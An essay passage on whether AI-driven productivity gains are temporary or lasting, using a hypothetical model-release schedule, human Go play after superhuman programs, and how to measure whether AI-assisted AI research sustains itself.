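AI's benefits don't necessarily fade. A newer model might write cleaner code or tidy up the old code, and the projects would then speed up again. Suppose a new model arrives every six months and makes a team 10% more productive each time. The team's output grows by 21% a year, which looks like a permanent speed-up, but the growth stops when new models stop arriving. Someone who measured only the first six months after each release would see a series of one-off gains rather than the steady growth visible over three years.

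Go is the closest example of what happens when further improvement in AI stops mattering to people. Programs have kept getting stronger since 2017, but they were already so far ahead that the extra strength probably makes little difference to a human student. The burst of change in openings ended within a few years. The quality of human play was still well above its old level in 2021, when Shin and colleagues' data end. These results look more like a temporary speed-up than a lasting one, though only for human players, who each have to learn the game for themselves.

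AI researchers are trying to change the tool they use, and it changes with every generation. A rising share of work done by AI doesn't show whether the process sustains itself, because companies are also adding chips and staff. Better evidence would be successive models arriving sooner, or improving by more, than the extra chips and staff can explain. Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate something close to this. Data from several more generations of models would make the answer depend much less on guesses about how productive each one makes its developers.
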